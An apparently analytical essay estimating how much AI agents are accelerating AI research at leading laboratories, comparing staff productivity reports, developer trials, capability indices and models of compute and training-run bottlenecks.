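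The index figure depends heavily on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across the different analyses, and a figure of only 1.4 when the calculation includes other laboratories' models. Greenblatt's formulas, run in reverse, show how much this matters for any claim about staff:

| Overall speed-up | Research speed-up needed | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
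| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (other laboratories' models included) | 1.60 | 2.3 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's index) | 2.35 | 4.7 |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 3.85 | 11.6 |

Kwa's central estimate fits the 1.4 figure almost perfectly. If the figure is 1.9, progress is faster than expected from the merged code, perhaps because AI helps with much more than coding. Neither figure leaves a large loss of speed for a bottleneck to explain.

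The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Suppose the index normally rises 12 points a year. A single extra jump of 11 points would bring one year's rise to 23, or 1.9 times the usual amount, but so would a lasting change to nearly double the pace. The following year, the index would rise 12 points in the first case and 23 in the second. The internal models support the second case because they show progress continuing at the faster rate after the jump.

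METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year and found no strong diminishing returns. Its reasons are redacted. The conclusion deserves some weight because few outsiders have seen so much of a laboratory's data. However, the forecast covers one company and mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress could stall for a few weeks in a year that still looks fast overall.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

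METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it accounts for an overall speed-up of 1.72, and the labour speed-up needed to produce it falls from 4.7 to 3.8.

Experiment compute is separate from training compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

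Suppose labour and experiment compute both rose to 2.35 times what they would otherwise have been. In Greenblatt's formulas, their exponents add up to one, so research also goes 2.35 times faster, which is what an overall speed-up of 1.9 requires. The labour gain alone would have made research 1.6 times faster and overall progress 1.4 times faster. AI would then have caused 0.4 of the 0.9 increase in overall speed, or 44%.

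Tadepalli reasons from an incentive, so his result depends on whether Anthropic did expand experiment compute this much. If it did, the same facts could also support a forecast of a stall. Anthropic would have avoided a compute shortage by buying more compute, and progress would slow when it could no longer do so. If compute returned to its old trend and the labour gain stayed the same, the overall speed-up would fall from 1.9 to 1.4.

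### Working backwards from doubled progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's result to estimate how fast the staff must be working. If the overall rate of progress has doubled and training compute still grows at its old rate, research must be going more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 times if algorithms account for two thirds of normal progress, or 3 times if they account for half. She widens the range to 2–3 times because the measured acceleration is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

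Next she gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. The research speed-up is then the square root of the labour speed-up, so labour has to be 4 to 9 times faster. Finally, she allows for ideas getting harder to find. A laboratory that has made rapid progress for several months has already used up many of the easier ideas, so it needs more labour than at the start to keep the same pace. With this adjustment, she estimates that labour has to be about ten times faster, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

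Other estimates of the labour speed-up that would double overall progress vary widely:

| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formulas | 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project model, as Greenblatt understands it | about 8 |
| Cotra | about 10 |
| Anthropic, April 2026, on the scale of its staff survey | about 40 |

The last row comes from Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. In Greenblatt's formulas, this implies a labour weight of only 0.25, lower than any value he finds plausible. In effect, the company was predicting that a shortage of something else would soon limit what extra labour could add. By October, its models were improving nearly twice as fast, and staff were reporting a productivity gain of about twelvefold,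 so the prediction now looks too pessimistic about what labour can do.

The estimate matters because one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is AI doubling the overall pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

### The gap between twelvefold staff and doubled progress

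Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own estimate. But under Greenblatt's formulas, 12 times as much labour makes research 3.9 times faster and overall progress 2.9 times faster, while the index shows 1.9.

This is the kind of loss that might indicate a bottleneck. It is also just within METR's interval, so it could be measurement error. If the gap is real, any one of these explanations would be enough to close it:

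| Explanation | What would make 12 and 1.9 fit |
|---|---|
| Staff overestimate their gain | The true labour speed-up is 4.7 |
| The labour exponent is too high | It is 0.34 instead of 0.55 |
| Compute becomes scarce as labour grows | CES with equal weights and ρ of about −0.5 |
| The twelvefold gain is recent | Labour speed-up rose steadily from 1.5 to 12 over the year |
| Ideas have become harder to find | Four months of research at 2.35 times the normal pace |

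The timing explanation doesn't require anyone to have made an error. Staff report how productive they are now, while the index measures progress over a year. If the labour speed-up grew by a constant percentage each month from 1.5 to 12, the overall speed-up would average 1.9 over the year and reach 2.9 in the final month.

The last row quantifies Cotra's point about easier ideas. Suppose software efficiency normally triples in a year and each doubling of efficiency halves the progress from a given amount of effort. After four months at 2.35 times the normal research pace, the software is 1.64 times as efficient as it would have been at the normal pace. Maintaining the faster pace then takes 1.64 times as much effort, which raises the required labour speed-up from 4.7 to 11.6.

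Only the row about scarce compute describes anything like a bottleneck. Even there, compute isn't a strict bottleneck, because its elasticity would be 0.78, meaning 10% more compute would make research only about 8% faster.

The next doubling of the labour speed-up would help distinguish between the explanations. It would make research 46% faster with Greenblatt's exponent, 27% faster with an exponent of 0.34, and only 15% faster with ρ at −0.5. Monthly values of the index would also help, because if the twelvefold gain is real and recent, the latest months should show progress well above 1.9 times the old pace.

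On present evidence, overestimation and timing are the most likely explanations. In the spring, when Anthropic's survey put the gain at fourfold, Greenblatt guessed that the true labour speed-up was about 1.55 times. If he was right, the survey figure was 2.6 times too high. Dividing 12 by 2.6 gives 4.6, almost exactly what the index requires. The match could easily be a coincidence, since Greenblatt had low confidence in his guess. According to Mowshowitz, he had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which now looks too low.

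### What developer trials reveal about self-reports

METR has better evidence that people misjudge their own speed. In a trial from February to June 2025, it randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers would do with AI and which without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their estimate of 12 would become 8.4 and the predicted overall speed-up would fall from 2.9 to 2.5, which would close less than half the gap. The error might be smaller at Anthropic, where people have used agents every day for a long time, or larger, because it is hard to imagine doing twelve times the work by hand.

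A second trial, which began in August 2025, probably erred in the opposite direction. METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). The newly recruited developers' tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this problem worse.

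One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has three such tasks, and seven more that take 4.5 hours with AI and 5 without. All ten take 37.5 hours with AI and 95 without, a speed-up of 2.5. If the developer submits only the seven, the measured speed-up is 1.1.

Even the 2.5 may overstate the value, since the developer might never have done the three large tasks by hand. METR had this problem too, because some participants chose different kinds of work once they had agents. Others had trouble recording their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

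So trials in which people can withhold tasks tend to underestimate the speed-up, while surveys tend to overestimate it. METR (2026) found that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its coarse answer options and the way its questions were framed. Greenblatt would rather survey a few employees who understand exactly what "labour speed-up" means than a representative sample who don't.

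### OpenAI's figures for inputs, activity and results

OpenAI publishes more about its research inputs than Anthropic does. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and a member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In November, Udinmwen reported that top users were using $23,000 a day. These figures are costs, so they measure a gain only if the researchers spend the money well.

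Spending figures can be misleading, as they were at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Simon Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's spending, which stayed around $150 a day into July and then climbed to about $600 by late August. He guesses that researchers had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The climb began in late July, shortly after OpenAI restricted its training environment and processor time spent on reinforcement learning fell sharply. Other research continued, but a forecaster who looked only at spending would have seen no sign of the disruption.

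The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research results than spending is. OpenAI says that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but also says that its compute has grown a great deal since 2025. Without knowing how much it grew, nobody can tell whether the record came from staff working faster or from additional compute. If compute and the number of same-sized experiments both doubled, faster coding would not have increased the number of experiments.

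Agents also seem to have relieved one small bottleneck at OpenAI. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failed experiments. Attendance has declined, one team has stopped holding sessions, and researchers post fewer requests in a main support channel. OpenAI doesn't know of another channel staffed by people that has taken over those requests. This evidence is partly anecdotal, but a drop in requests for help is more informative than a rise in lines of code, because it shows that people wait less.

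The success rates in the November report can be turned into a rough estimate of time lost. Suppose three kinds of task would each take a person three hours. An agent tries each one first, a person spends 20 minutes checking the result, and the person redoes whatever failed:

| Task | Agent succeeds | Average human time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on training runs | 79% | 58 minutes | 3.1 |
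| Research tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 117 minutes | 1.5 |
| Complex coding for inference | 25% | 155 minutes | 1.2 |

Someone who does equal numbers of each type of task becomes 1.6 times faster overall. Complex inference coding used to take a third of their time and now takes 47%. The checking time is invented, but the calculation shows why the average success rate is a poor guide to the overall speedup, because the tasks that agents fail take up a larger share of the working day.

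OpenAI's November report organizes its measures from inputs through process to outputs. It also includes figures on how researchers spend their time and what they think of AI. It lists lines of code changed, experiments, and OpenAI's own capability index as outputs. For finding a bottleneck, only the index counts as the final output, because lines of code and experiments can both multiply without models improving any faster.

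### Google's code and Google's pace

Google's safety report for its latest flagship model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is more cautious. It concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. Yet a Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), says the same report describes agents writing most of Google's production code and fixing bugs, with people required to review every change before it goes in.

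Google's leaders sound less cautious. 凤凰网 quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that AI development inside the company is accelerating. Vihan Jain, who leads work on self-improvement for Gemini, wrote that requests for post-training resources were shifting from raw chips to quotas for using Argon. That would suggest that people now compete for inference compute for agents, among other inputs. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited AI with helping to produce better models and faster releases.

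In that run, Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, each with a different trade-off between speed and depth. A company can release several such variants in quick succession without its best model improving any faster, so the number of releases is weak evidence of the pace of improvement. The safety report is better evidence because it assessed acceleration directly. But it may already be out of date, since Brin said that Google was several models further along internally.

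The two accounts can be reconciled. If agents made Google's researchers 1.5 times faster, research would go 1.25 times faster and overall progress 1.17 times faster. People inside the company would notice the change every day, but an assessment could reasonably call the effect on the whole loop insignificant. A gain of 17% could also fail to show up in a capability index, given that different analyses of Anthropic's index produce figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

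## Testing whether experiment compute is the limit

Agents can write experiments faster than a laboratory's processors can run them. The agents need processors too, and so do the final training runs and the paying users. Experiments get what the other three leave, so experiment compute can grow slowly while the total grows fast. Here is an invented laboratory whose stock of processors grows 2.6-fold in a year:

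| Use | Before | A year later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users | 30 | 90 | 3.0 |
| Final training runs | 7 | 35 | 5.0 |
| Research agents | 5 | 50 | 10.0 |
| Experiments | 58 | 85 | 1.5 |
| Total | 100 | 260 | 2.6 |

Two of these growth rates are real figures from Epoch AI. It finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and in November 2026 its *Data Insights* estimated that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in that same year. A laboratory that matched the two one-year figures and kept the same share of its processors for agents would end the year with 1.8 times as much agent work for each unit of experiment compute.

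### How laboratories divide their compute

The newest figures come from Anthropic's filing to go public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion, or 40% of the total, for serving customers. Customers' share has fallen, and Anthropic spent more on research compute in six months than in all of 2025, so paying users have not crowded out research there.

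Research and development covers more than experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of it goes to the final runs that produce released models. They compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese companies:

| Company | R&D compute over a year | Share for final runs | The rest, as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
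| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| Z.ai (2024–25) | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax (2024–25) | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 |

The rest includes experiments at various scales, but also synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments use processors less fully than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs, so their share of the calculations is smaller than their share of the spending.

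### How long labour would take to outrun compute

Compute gets scarcer only if effective labour (the number of staff times their labour speed-up) grows faster than experiment compute. Before AI agents, OpenAI's staff grew more slowly than its compute.

Suppose staff double every year, the low end of the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite for leading laboratories. In the CES formula with equal weights and ρ = −1, compute binds once effective labour has grown nine times as much as experiment compute. The wait depends on how fast AI raises the labour speed-up:

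| Yearly growth in labour speed-up | Experiment compute grows 2.6-fold a year | Experiment compute grows 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | never |
| 2-fold | 5.1 years | never |
| 3-fold | 2.6 years | 5.4 years |
| 6-fold | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But if compute for experiments grows only 1.5-fold, as in the invented laboratory above, the 5.1 years shrink to 2.2. The table is even more sensitive to ρ. With ρ at −0.2, the 2.6 years become 13.

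### Two answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution from what laboratories actually bought. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one laboratory in one year. Over that decade compute became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that keeps its costs down responds by using more compute per employee, and the size of the response reveals the elasticity, σ:

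ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant.

The two inputs are substitutes if compute per employee rises by more than 1% for every 1% rise in relative wages, and complements if it rises by less. When they are complements, a shortage of one holds back the other. Whitfill and Wu use this equation to estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

Their other equation replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments cost more as the largest models grow, even while compute gets cheaper. With this change, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, so it is sensible to read the estimate as about zero.

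The same history can give two answers about whether experiment compute is the limit. In a hypothetical laboratory, research compute and the largest training run both grow 1,000-fold over several years, while staff grow tenfold and the price of compute relative to wages falls to a tenth of what it was.

- **Counting raw compute:** compute per employee has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices. Since 100 is 10², σ is 2.
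- **Counting near-frontier experiments:** the laboratory can run as many as before, so there are a tenth as many per employee. Each needs 1,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. A tenfold response to a 100-fold change makes σ 0.5.

Some of the data are weak. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job adverts and sites such as Glassdoor. The weakest figure is research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. The regression absorbs a constant error in the ratio, but the estimate would be distorted if the true ratio changed over time. Holding the ratio constant also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant for the whole decade, so the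 near-zero estimate depends on how headcount changed.

Nobody knows the ratio of experiment compute to training compute well, even for a single year. For OpenAI in 2024, Denain and Wu's figures put all other research compute at 9.4 times that of the final training runs, while Whitfill and Wu's figures put the ratio at one third. Some of this 28-fold gap probably arises because the sources define "training" differently.

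Whitfill and Wu reran both equations in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar:

| Version | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

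That description makes the estimates in the raw-compute column look more reliable than they are. Pricing compute differently gives an estimate of 0.89, which reverses the conclusion because labour and compute are complements at that value. The high estimates would also fall towards 1 if better software lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same processors. The raw figures would then overstate the price of useful compute and understate how much of it the laboratory used.

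The near-frontier column is more stable but depends on a stronger assumption. One argument in its favour, from Whitfill and Wu, is that adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the answer if raw compute were the right input, yet it changed the answer completely. Both also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls the findings inconclusive. That seems right, because the estimates give a forecaster good reason to consider an elasticity near zero but not to settle on it.

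### Do useful experiments have to grow with the largest models?

Cheaper chips and better software let a laboratory run more useful tests every year if tests on small models reliably predict results on large ones. But if a test has to be close to full size, each useful experiment costs more with every generation of models. Most of the disagreement about compute is about which of these is closer to the truth.

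In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson points out that training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite recent yearly growth of 3.3-fold in the stock of chips and fivefold in the size of training runs. At those rates, the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run falls by a third each year, and to an eighth of its starting level after five years.

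But a leading laboratory's compute has grown faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of 384,000 Nvidia H100 processors at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. This 4.5-fold rise is almost enough to keep up with training runs, so Davidson's argument is weaker for the laboratories that matter most to a forecast.

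OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta cannot keep increasing their compute faster than the world's total grows. Epoch AI estimates that together they used probably less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they took all the rest, their supply would a little more than double. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total, and the number of near-frontier experiments would start to fall unless training runs also grew more slowly.

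Newer evidence conflicts on whether training methods improve more slowly for small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better methods improve training efficiency 1.5-fold a year on small models and 2.5-fold on the largest. Over five years, that compounds to about 8-fold and 98-fold, so a laboratory that measured only small models would see less than half of the progress on a logarithmic scale. But Cunningham and colleagues also report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a very small model by today's standards, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found only for the largest models.

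Even a gain that depends on model size may be predictable from small runs. If a method saves 5% on a small model, 10% on a model ten times larger and 15% on a model a hundred times larger, a researcher can guess that it is worth a full-scale test. But small runs cannot find a method that does nothing until a model reaches some minimum size.

The spending figures fit the idea that experiments grow with the largest models. OpenAI's research budget was 35 times MiniMax's, but their ratios of other research spending to spending on final runs differed by less than a factor of three. However, companies may simply divide their budgets in similar ways.

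Laboratories with little compute also provide evidence about whether experiment compute is the limit. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. This is weak evidence about the frontier, because followers can copy what already works. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's report that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, which takes far less compute than the many experiments it can replace.

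Whether experiment compute is the limit probably depends on the kind of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes little compute, as in making trained models run faster, and least where it takes a lot, as in changing a model's architecture. Some of the work that takes little compute also has limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses a processor at 50% of its potential can only become twice as fast. A laboratory could therefore make quick gains until the remaining ideas all need large runs. A forecaster who extrapolated from those gains would fail to predict the stall that follows.

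### The case that compute need not stop acceleration

Economists' estimates of how well labour replaces capital imply a low limit on how much AI research can speed up with fixed compute. An elasticity of 0.7, estimated from American manufacturing, implies a maximum speed-up of about six times. Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research, partly because they come from industries like washing-machine manufacture, which have no equivalent of trying an idea on a smaller model first.

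He also thinks smarter researchers would get more out of each experiment. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best rather than its median. Taken literally, that speedup alone would reach the manufacturing limit, but the respondents were guessing about a kind of company nobody has seen.

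Davidson's last argument is that there are several routes to better AI, such as better experiments, extrapolation from small models, and scaffolding (software around a model that helps it use tools and divide up a task), so compute stops progress only if it blocks all of them. CES instead assumes that the scarcest input sets the limit. Davidson's argument is strong for short periods, when a lab can turn to routes that need little compute. It is weaker over several years if those routes run out.

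Even so, he gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra processors. A 100,000-fold increase in a year is so large that someone could give it a 10% chance and still expect research to go several times faster on the same chips.

The five researchers in Forethought's interviews also estimated some of these gains separately for their imagined company of fast AI copies:

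| Researcher | Fewer bugs | Better experiment design | Smaller experiments | Better use of staff and processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times faster | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5–2 | less than fewer bugs | more than fewer bugs | about as much as fewer bugs |
| 3 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 10–100 |
| 4 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "massively" | very little |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.10–1.15 | 1.15–1.20 | 1.05 |

The last column shows the effect on a whole project, and the other columns show effects on its experiments. If the gains multiplied, Researcher 5's estimates would make experiments about 1.5 times faster, and Researcher 1's about 1.9 times. Researcher 3's lowest estimates would multiply to 400, but Researcher 3 expected overall progress to be only 20 times faster, so the gains must overlap or run into some other limit.

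One sceptical interviewee said that good researchers already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could choose. Another sceptic named generative adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other, as another method that may work only at large scale. Choosing the scale carefully would only partly help with this. But one interviewee thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case identifying them in advance would help a lot.

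### Choosing experiments better instead of buying processors

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments, each using one unit of compute, and 10 prove useful. If it could recognise the 90 failures halfway through and stop them, it would use 55 units instead of 100, and could run 1.8 times as many experiments with the same compute. If choosing experiments better also doubled the useful share to 20%, 100 experiments would use 60 units. The original 100 units would then produce about 33 useful results instead of 10.

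That is worth as much as 15 months of growth in compute at 2.6-fold a year. But it is a one-time gain, because choices can't improve once they are always right, and some failures appear only at the end of a run. Agents could also lower the useful share by making experiments so easy to launch that people stop thinking about which ones to run. If that share fell from 10% to 5%, a laboratory would need twice the compute for the same results.

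Agents could also get more out of the same processors by keeping them busy. Denain and Wu assume that even pre-training, the long first phase of training, uses only 15–35% of a processor's theoretical speed, and that reinforcement learning uses less. Part of this gap is due to physical limits and will remain, but an agent watching the experiments could reduce the part caused by crashed jobs and waiting between runs.

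A forecaster can test for this substitution by tracking useful results per processor-hour. If the ratio rises as agents improve, labour is replacing compute. If it stays flat while agents get much better, the pessimistic values of ρ become more plausible.

### What would relieve a shortage, and how fast

A lab can add experiment compute most quickly by reassigning processors that serve paying users or are reserved for a planned training run. This reduces revenue or delays a model, but needs no new hardware.

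Renting compute is the next quickest option, and Anthropic has recently done a lot of it. According to Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second. Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the quarter's revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. These figures imply that spending rose from about $5.6 billion to $9.8 billion in three months, so the short-term compute was more than enough to account for the entire rise.

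Anthropic was short of compute and fixed the shortage within a quarter by buying more. It could afford to, with $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count. When a company has that much cash, a shortage is likely to affect its costs before its research. Buying more compute also requires a supplier with spare processors, and Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

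New processors take longer. Epoch AI's documentation assumes that OpenAI starts using a chip between one and a half and six months after Nvidia sells it. Before the sale, a manufacturer has to make the chip, obtain high-speed memory for it and join the two in a single package. The data centre then needs a building and a grid connection. A company needs all of these in fixed proportions, so if it has chips for 3 gigawatts, packaged memory for 2 and grid connections for 1.5, it can run only 1.5 gigawatts, and ordering more chips will not help.

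Finished processors sitting in storage suggest a shortage of power or buildings, while late deliveries suggest a shortage of memory, packaging or chip production. Replacing older processors with newer ones can partly relieve a power shortage. By Epoch AI's figures, one of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors does 2.5 times as many calculations as an H100 on about 1.4 times the power, so the replacement gives roughly 1.8 times the compute from the same power connection.

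OpenAI and Anthropic plan to spend heavily on compute over the next few years. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 a year later, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at about $800 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure and adds that the company intends to set up its own data centres.

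Based on Anthropic's deals, the investment research firm 22V Research (2026) expects the company's power capacity to grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade. The chip company Broadcom expects to meet 5 gigawatts of demand in 2027 and 10 in 2028. Under 22V's forecast, Anthropic's power capacity would grow between 1.7-fold and twofold a year. That is slower than the recent 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity, although more efficient chips would make up some of the difference.

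Averages like these don't show when new capacity arrives. If a data centre due in March opens in September, a laboratory stays at its old capacity for six more months and then gets a sudden increase. For forecasting temporary stalls, the delivery dates of the largest sites matter more than the total for 2030.

### Signs before, during and after a shortage

Experiments should wait longer for processors before compute becomes the limit. Queue length is a poor measure of this. An unnamed reader, commenting on an interview in the newsletter ChinaTalk, wrote that research teams get fixed compute budgets and always queue enough experiments to keep the processors full. If so, a full queue is normal. Agents can also fill the queue with minor variations of little value. The waiting time of the most important jobs is a better measure, but outages and security restrictions can also increase it, so they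 need to be ruled out before a rise is attributed to a shortage of chips.

Another early sign is that compute becomes harder to get inside a laboratory. Where teams can trade their allocations, as some laboratories may allow, the price rises. Elsewhere, managers have to cancel more valuable projects to make room for new ones. Customer demand can also make compute scarcer. Anthropic's expensive rentals could have come from research or from customers, since its revenue grew 45% in the same quarter. If customers are the cause, their share of processors should rise at the same time.

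Job offers may help outsiders tell whether compute is scarce. Researchers value a promise of compute more when it is scarce, so laboratories should promise more of it. Forecasters could look for such promises in Epoch AI's daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, though postings may omit what recruiters offer in private. Promises can also grow because compute has become cheaper, larger models need larger experiments, or companies are competing for a few famous people. They point to scarcity only if the compute promised grows faster than the laboratory's average compute per researcher.

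Once compute is the limit, the amount of code should keep growing while the number of completed experiments does not. OpenAI's record number of experiments in August does not fit this pattern, but its compute was growing too. A flat count can also mislead if experiments are getting bigger. A laboratory that goes from 100 small runs a week to 50 runs of four times the size has doubled its experimental work, so runs have to be counted separately by size. The extra code may also have nothing to do with experiments. If slow evaluation is the problem, finished runs will pile up while some processors stand idle. In a compute shortage, the processors are busy and runs wait to start.

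If experiment compute is the limit, progress should jump soon after new processors start work, because the laboratory already has ideas waiting to be tested. But the laboratory may use the processors for a larger training run, which would improve its models without speeding up research. A forecaster can distinguish the two by tracking how much compute new methods need to reach an old score. That amount will fall faster than before if research has sped up, but not if the laboratory has only done a larger training run.

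New processors may also arrive in the same month as a better research agent, and then the laboratory's total output does not reveal which of them caused a jump. Comparing teams can separate the two effects if the processors arrive in stages. If extra compute caused the jump, the teams that get it first should speed up first, even though every team has the new agent. The size of their gain also helps to estimate ρ, since at a labour speed-up of 10 it should be about twice as large if ρ is −1 as under Cobb-Douglas.

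## Testing whether waiting time and coordination between agents are the limit

Even a laboratory with unlimited processors may still have to wait for training runs to finish. Each update to a model starts from the result of the one before, so extra processors shorten a run only up to a point. Poor coordination can also slow research, because a thousand agents working at once may repeat one another's experiments or never use what the others have found.

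### The training run as a minimum

Suppose that each generation of models takes a laboratory 180 days, and that 60 of those days are one unbroken training run. Agents speed up the other 120 days of work:

| Speed of the other work | Days per generation | Speed-up | Training run's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 180 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 2 times faster | 120 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 4 times faster | 90 | 2.0 | 67% |
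| 10 times faster | 72 | 2.5 | 83% |
| Instant | 60 | 3.0 | 100% |

In practice the steps overlap, because researchers can prepare the next model while the current one trains. In the example, that would cut the interval between models to 120 days before any speed-up. But if the laboratory has processors for only one such run at a time, the interval still can't fall below 60 days, so faster research could at most double the pace. Researchers who work during the run also have only the old model to help them.

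The laboratory can choose to train for a shorter time. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in their report for Forethought on whether automated research would keep accelerating. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could put the whole gain into a more capable model, or it could finish the run in a third of the time and put the remaining tenfold gain into capability. In the 180-day example, the shorter run would take 20 days, and the maximum speed-up would rise from 3 to 9. The laboratory would give up about a third of the gain in capability, since a factor of 3 uses up 1.6 of the 4.9 doublings in a factor of 30.

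In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates how much making this choice repeatedly slows acceleration. His median guess is that once AI does all the research, software has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training runs also have to take half as long, which uses up a sixth doubling and makes acceleration take about 20% longer. The effect is larger in more extreme scenarios. If a single doubling of software were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

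His simulation produces a much longer delay. It starts with 100-day training runs when software is already doubling about every month. An acceleration that would otherwise have taken 5 months then takes 16, or 10 if the runs start at 30 days. The 20% figure is based on the assumption that the laboratory has been shortening its runs all along, whereas in the simulation automation arrives before the runs have been shortened. A forecaster who expects a sudden jump in automation should therefore allow for a longer delay than one who expects a gradual change.

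Both calculations assume that runs can keep getting shorter. An efficiency gain that reduces the compute per update but not the number of updates may save much less time than compute, and Davidson accepts that retraining could then slow progress much more. But some improvements don't require a new run from scratch. Laboratories can improve the scaffolding around an existing model or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose.

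### A cap on how much research can happen at once

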